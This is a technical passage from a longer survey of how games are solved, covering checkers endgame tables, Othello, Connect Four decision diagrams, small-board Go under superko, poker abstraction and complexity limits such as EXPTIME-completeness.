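Schaeffer and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the game and forwards from the start. Working backwards, they found the result of every position with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten. These 39 trillion positions are only about one in 13 million of all positions in the game, but players must capture when they can, so a game soon reaches one of them. The table takes up 237 GB, with about 154 positions per byte.

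One program worked forwards, keeping a tree of the proof so far and choosing which position to examine next. It used proof-number search, which estimates how many more positions the program must settle to prove a result and expands the branch where that number is smallest. Other programs then searched from the chosen position, often as far as the endgame table. The stored tree has about 10^7 positions, each backed by a search of about 10^7 more. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that alpha-beta search without the table would have to examine about 10^21 positions, even with perfect move ordering.

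The first three moves show how much pruning saved. There are roughly 300 ways to play them, and over 100 of these repeat a position that another order of moves reaches. The proof needed only 19:

- Black has seven first moves. To show that one of them draws, the proof covers all seven White replies to it, with one Black answer to each.
- To show that five of the others can't win, it needs one White reply to each. Each reply forces Black to capture, so there is only one third move to examine.
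- The last one also needs one White reply, but there Black has seven possible third moves.

For the last of these first moves, a different White reply would have forced a capture and left only one line to examine. Human experts thought that line was winning for Black, so the team chose the reply that left seven lines.

The search examined about 15.1 million positions from the tree. For the proof, 3.3 million would have been enough, but the program had no way to identify them in advance.

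### Othello by guessing first

Othello has roughly 10^58 possible lines of play. Even with perfect move ordering, an alpha-beta search that did not detect repeated positions would examine about 10^29 of them, more than the estimated number of positions in the game. Takizawa's programs searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total.

Takizawa began with all Othello positions that have 50 empty squares, which occur ten moves into the game. There are 2,958,551 of them, counting rotations and reflections as the same position. An existing Othello program, Edax, spent ten seconds estimating the result of each. Takizawa then picked 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw.

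To prove these predictions, another program chose positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched each one to the end of the game. If a result differed from the prediction, the program used the actual result to work out which positions it now needed. This took about 1.5 billion searches of about a billion positions each. At the speed Takizawa gives for Edax, one 3 GHz processor core would need about 1,300 years to do them all.

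A wrong guess wastes time but doesn't affect the proof, because the proof uses only exact results. Much of the time went on positions where one player was clearly ahead. Good players avoid such positions, but a proof has to show that every bad move is bad, and Edax's estimates may be less reliable in these positions.

### Connect Four as sets of positions

Böck's program stores sets of Connect Four positions in binary decision diagrams instead of handling the positions one at a time. A binary decision diagram is a graph in which each node represents a yes-or-no question and has one edge for each answer. Following the edges for a particular position shows whether it is in the set. The diagram stores identical parts of the graph only once.

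There are 2^49, or about 563 trillion, strings of 50 zeros and ones with an even number of ones. To decide whether a string belongs to this set, we only need to remember whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, so the diagram needs one node for the first digit and two for each later one, 99 in all. This is the same idea as merging positions, applied to partial descriptions of a position instead of histories. Two partial descriptions share a node if the same completions put them in the set.

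Connect Four positions also take 50 yes-or-no variables in Böck's encoding, seven for each of the seven columns and one for whose turn it is. The program first works forwards, computing the set of all positions after one move, two moves and so on up to 42. Then it works backwards and splits each set into three:

1. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
2. It is drawn if it isn't won and some move leads to a draw.
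3. Otherwise it is lost.

Each step applies to a whole set at once. The backward and forward passes together took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory. An earlier team estimated that its method would need 93 days and 192 GB.

The saving depends on how regular the sets of positions are. Böck could store all 4.5 trillion positions in a diagram with about 60 million nodes, or some 76,000 positions per node. Separating won positions from lost ones takes more nodes per position. After 27 moves there are 205 billion positions, and storing their results takes over 1.1 billion nodes, or fewer than 190 positions per node.

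Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann proved in 2011 that if the variables describe the board cell by cell, the number of nodes a diagram needs to represent all positions still grows exponentially with the smaller of the board's width and height, whatever the order of the variables. Böck's encoding is different, but its diagrams seem to grow similarly. Adding a seventh row to the standard board multiplies the number of positions by 36 and the largest number of nodes in memory by about 7.5.

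Formulas can describe sets of positions too. Zandvliet (2020), in *Adapting IC3 for Combinatorial Two-Player Games*, adapted a hardware verification method that uses a solver to build such formulas. The method gave correct answers for small games but was very slow when there were many positions, mainly because of the step meant to extend a fact about one position to many similar ones.

### The opening position or every position

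Takizawa's Othello program never loses, but it may miss a win if the opponent makes a mistake. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024; journal version November 2026) defines a level between weak and strong solving. A semi-strong solution gives the exact result of every position that can arise when one player, whether first or second, always makes a best move, with a fixed rule for ties, and the other may play anything.

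These are the numbers of positions that each level required:

| Game | Weak | Semi-strong | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 96 million | 499 million | 4.5 trillion |
| Othello on a 6 × 6 board | 1.3 billion | 43 billion | more than 4.5 trillion |

The first two Connect Four figures are optimistic, because the program looked up the best moves in Böck's solution and always tried them first. The program behind the strong Othello figure ran out of storage after listing positions with up to 25 of the 36 squares filled.

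In Connect Four, solving every position (a strong solution) involves about 47,000 times as many positions as proving the result from the opening (a weak solution). Siefke (2026), in a thesis on the board game Konane, also set a smaller target for strong solutions, aiming for boards up to 6 × 6, compared with 8 × 8 for weak solutions.

A semi-strong solution would not be enough to check practicality, because it leaves out most positions that arise after both players have made mistakes.

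### Go when the past matters

Several of the games solved in 2026 are Go on small boards. Under the positional superko rule, no move may recreate any earlier position of the whole board. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on all the earlier positions, so two histories that reach the same board can have different results. Treating the set of earlier boards as part of the position is safe, but then almost no positions repeat.

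Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, found a safe way to reuse results. Suppose the program has proved that White wins from some board and later reaches the same board by another route. The old proof still holds if three conditions are met:

- None of the boards that White creates in the proof has already occurred on the new route. Otherwise one of White's winning moves might now be illegal.
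- Every earlier board that made one of Black's moves illegal in the proof has also occurred on the new route. Otherwise Black might have a new option.
- White has lost no stones on the new route at points that the proof counts as White's territory without playing on.

The new route may make some of Black's moves illegal, but that only takes options away from the loser. The program keeps a short summary with each proof, so it can test the conditions without rereading the proof. If the summary isn't enough to decide, the program searches the position from scratch.

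On the 3 × 7 board, the program needed 112 million steps with this method and 664 billion without it, about 6,000 times as many, and got the same answer both times. The program took 16 minutes on six processor threads to prove that Black wins every point on the 5 × 5 board. The previous program took 5.25 hours with six processes, though on a slower computer.

The choice of rule against repetition can change the result as well as the work needed to find it. Earlier work on the 4 × 7 board used a simpler rule and found that Black wins all 28 points. Under superko, Black wins by only 12. Exhaustive solving is nowhere near possible on the standard board. The work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added, and Kharma and Schintke estimate that even a 6 × 6 board would take about 50 days on their 192-thread machine.

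### Cheaper positions and finished strategies

In other games, the main gain came from spending less time on each position. Slatton solved nearly all versions of Quoridor on boards of up to 28 squares (*Solving Quoridor*, blog post, May 2026). Players race across the board and can place walls, but no wall may cut off a player's last route to the goal. Checking a wall requires a path search, and there may be about 100 possible walls on each turn.

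Merging repeated positions made the program twice as fast, and mirror symmetry doubled the speed again. The main advance was a table of all 2,532,560 arrangements of walls on a 5 × 5 board, which let the program look up whether a wall was legal. The full 9 × 9 board has about 10^20 arrangements, too many for such a table.

Once someone has found a strategy, a much simpler program can check it. *The square achievement game on n × n boards* (2026) solves the 5 × 5 version of a game in which players claim points on a grid and try to complete a square. The solution covered 179 million positions and produced a table of moves for the first player. A separate checker then tried every possible reply to those moves and confirmed that the first player always wins.

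The work of checking even one fixed strategy grows quickly with the size of the board. *The transversal achievement game on a square grid* (2026) concerns a game in which a player tries to claim one square in every row and every column. With the first player's strategy fixed, the second player can reach 4,875 different endings on a 4 × 4 board, 485,760 on 5 × 5 and 75,799,185 on 6 × 6.

### Why hidden cards change the rules

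Everything so far relies on both players seeing the whole position. In poker they don't, so a program can't work out the best move at one node without considering other nodes.

Suppose A and B each put 1 into a pot. A gets a king or a jack, each half the time, and B doesn't see it. A king wins if the cards are compared and a jack loses. A can check, which ends the game with a comparison, or bet 1 more. B can then fold or call. These are A's gains:

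```
king: A --- check ---> 1
       \
        bet ---> B --- fold ---> 1
                  \
                   call ---> 2

jack: A --- check ---> -1
       \
        bet ---> B --- fold ---> 1
                  \
                   call ---> -2
```

B's two nodes form an information set, a group of nodes that the player to move can't tell apart, so B has to play the same way at both. Backward induction would break this rule by having B fold against the king and call against the jack. A would then check with the jack, and the game would be worth (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

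With best play, A always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time, while B calls two thirds of the time. A then averages 5/3 with the king and −1 with the jack, so the game is worth 1/3 to A. B's best reply depends on how often A bluffs. B should always fold if A never bluffs and always call if A always does. So neither of B's nodes has a value of its own that a program could store and pass up the tree.

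For the same reason, a program can't always merge subgames that look identical. In limit poker, where bets have a fixed size, A can bet, B raise and A call, or A can check, B bet, A raise and B call. Both sequences leave the same pot, the same cards on the table and the same player to act. But B made the last raise in the first sequence and A made it in the second, so the players have different reasons to suspect a strong hand. Merging the two would discard this information.

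### Merging cards that play the same

Poker is symmetric between suits, even though players can't see each other's cards. No suit ranks above another, so swapping spades and hearts throughout the deck changes neither the chances nor the payoffs. The swap has to apply to the player's own cards and the shared cards together, because a spade in the hand is worth more if there are spades on the table.

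In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in three stages. Burnside's lemma gives the number of different situations a player can face, ignoring the betting:

| Cards the player has seen | All situations | Up to suit swaps | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 private | 1,326 | 169 | 7.8 |
| and 3 shared | 25,989,600 | 1,286,792 | 20.2 |
| and a fourth | 1,221,511,200 | 55,190,538 | 22.1 |
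| and a fifth | 56,189,515,200 | 2,428,287,420 | 23.1 |

The four suits can be rearranged in 24 ways, so suit symmetry can shrink a game by a factor of at most 24. Michael Bowling and colleagues used it to reduce two-player limit hold'em from about 3.19 × 10^14 information sets to 1.38 × 10^13 when they solved the game in 2015. The remaining computation took 68 days on 4,800 processor cores. Their program repeatedly improved both players' strategies until an ideal opponent could gain, on average, less than a thousandth of the larger compulsory bet per hand. The solution is therefore extremely close to an equilibrium but not exact.

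Gilpin and Sandholm (2007), in *Lossless Abstraction of Imperfect Information Games*, generalised the idea. Their "ordered game isomorphism" defines when two possible deals are equivalent. Complete deals are equivalent if they give the same payoffs after every sequence of bets. Partial deals are equivalent if their possible continuations can be paired so that each pair is equivalent. The program merges equivalent cards only if they are alternatives at the same point of the same deal.

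Take a deck of two jacks and two kings, with one card for each player. There are 4 × 3 = 12 deals. The two jacks always lead to the same payoffs, and so do the two kings, so the merged game has four deals:

| A's card | B's card | Original deals | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| jack | jack | 2 | 1/6 |
| jack | king | 4 | 1/3 |
| king | jack | 4 | 1/3 |
| king | king | 2 | 1/6 |

The merged game must keep these probabilities. If it treated the four deals as equally likely, players would expect a matching card too often.

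Gilpin and Sandholm proved that any Nash equilibrium of the merged game converts easily into one of the original. A player plays both jacks the way the merged strategy plays "jack". The theorem requires that everyone sees all the bets and that the cards have a ranking. Their algorithm, GameShrink, works on the tree of possible deals, without the betting, so it never builds the much larger game tree.

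They used it to solve Rhode Island Hold'em, a simplified poker game with one private card per player, two shared cards and three rounds of betting. Its tree has 3.1 billion nodes. Finding an equilibrium means solving a linear program, a set of linear constraints with a linear quantity to maximise. Each round adds 14 variables for every combination of cards a player can see and earlier betting, and a round can end without a fold in seven ways. The original program therefore has

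2 + 14 × (52 + 52 × 51 × 7 + 52 × 51 × 50 × 7²) = 91,224,226

variables and as many constraints. GameShrink reduced both numbers to 1,237,238, a factor of 74, and a computer could then solve the program in about eight days.

Swapping suits alone would reduce the number of variables by a factor of 13, to about 6.9 million. The remaining factor of 5.6 must come from other cards that play the same. For example, if the two shared cards have different suits, nobody can make a flush, so it no longer matters whether the second one matches the suit of the player's own card.

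The theorem guarantees that the merged game yields an equilibrium of the original, but not necessarily all of them. One is enough for someone who wants a good poker strategy, but a verifier checking practicality would face the same problem as with merged positions.

### What no reduction can do

Solving larger boards takes rapidly growing amounts of work, and for some games there is a proof that no method can avoid this in general. In 1984, J. M. Robson proved that deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in n × n checkers is EXPTIME-complete. This means that a program can solve the problem in time exponential in some power of the input's size, and that every other problem solvable in such time can be translated efficiently into this one.

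Some problems in EXPTIME provably take more than polynomial time. If checkers could be solved in polynomial time, these problems could be too, by translating them into checkers. So no combination of merging, symmetry, pruning or decision diagrams can solve every checkers position in time polynomial in the size of the board.

Chess on larger boards is also EXPTIME-complete. Othello and Hex on larger boards are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Their games last at most about as many moves as the board has squares, so a program can search the whole tree while storing only the current line of play. In checkers and chess, play can go on for exponentially many moves. The PSPACE results are weaker because they rule out polynomial-time methods only if some problems in PSPACE cannot be solved in polynomial time.

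Robson's result concerns how the work grows as boards get larger, so it doesn't limit how fast a program can solve the ordinary 8 × 8 game. It also doesn't rule out methods that are fast on most positions, or that reduce exponential work to much smaller exponential work, as alpha-beta search does.

It also doesn't settle how hard the opening positions are. Each board size has only one opening position, which may be easier to solve than the others. In Hex, a short argument shows the first player can win from the empty board of any size. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy as if they were second. The extra piece can't hurt, so both players would win, which is impossible. Yet deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete.

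The hardness results are also about running time relative to the size of the board, which is a compact description of an enormous tree. They don't apply when the tree is already written out, as it is for CheckMate.
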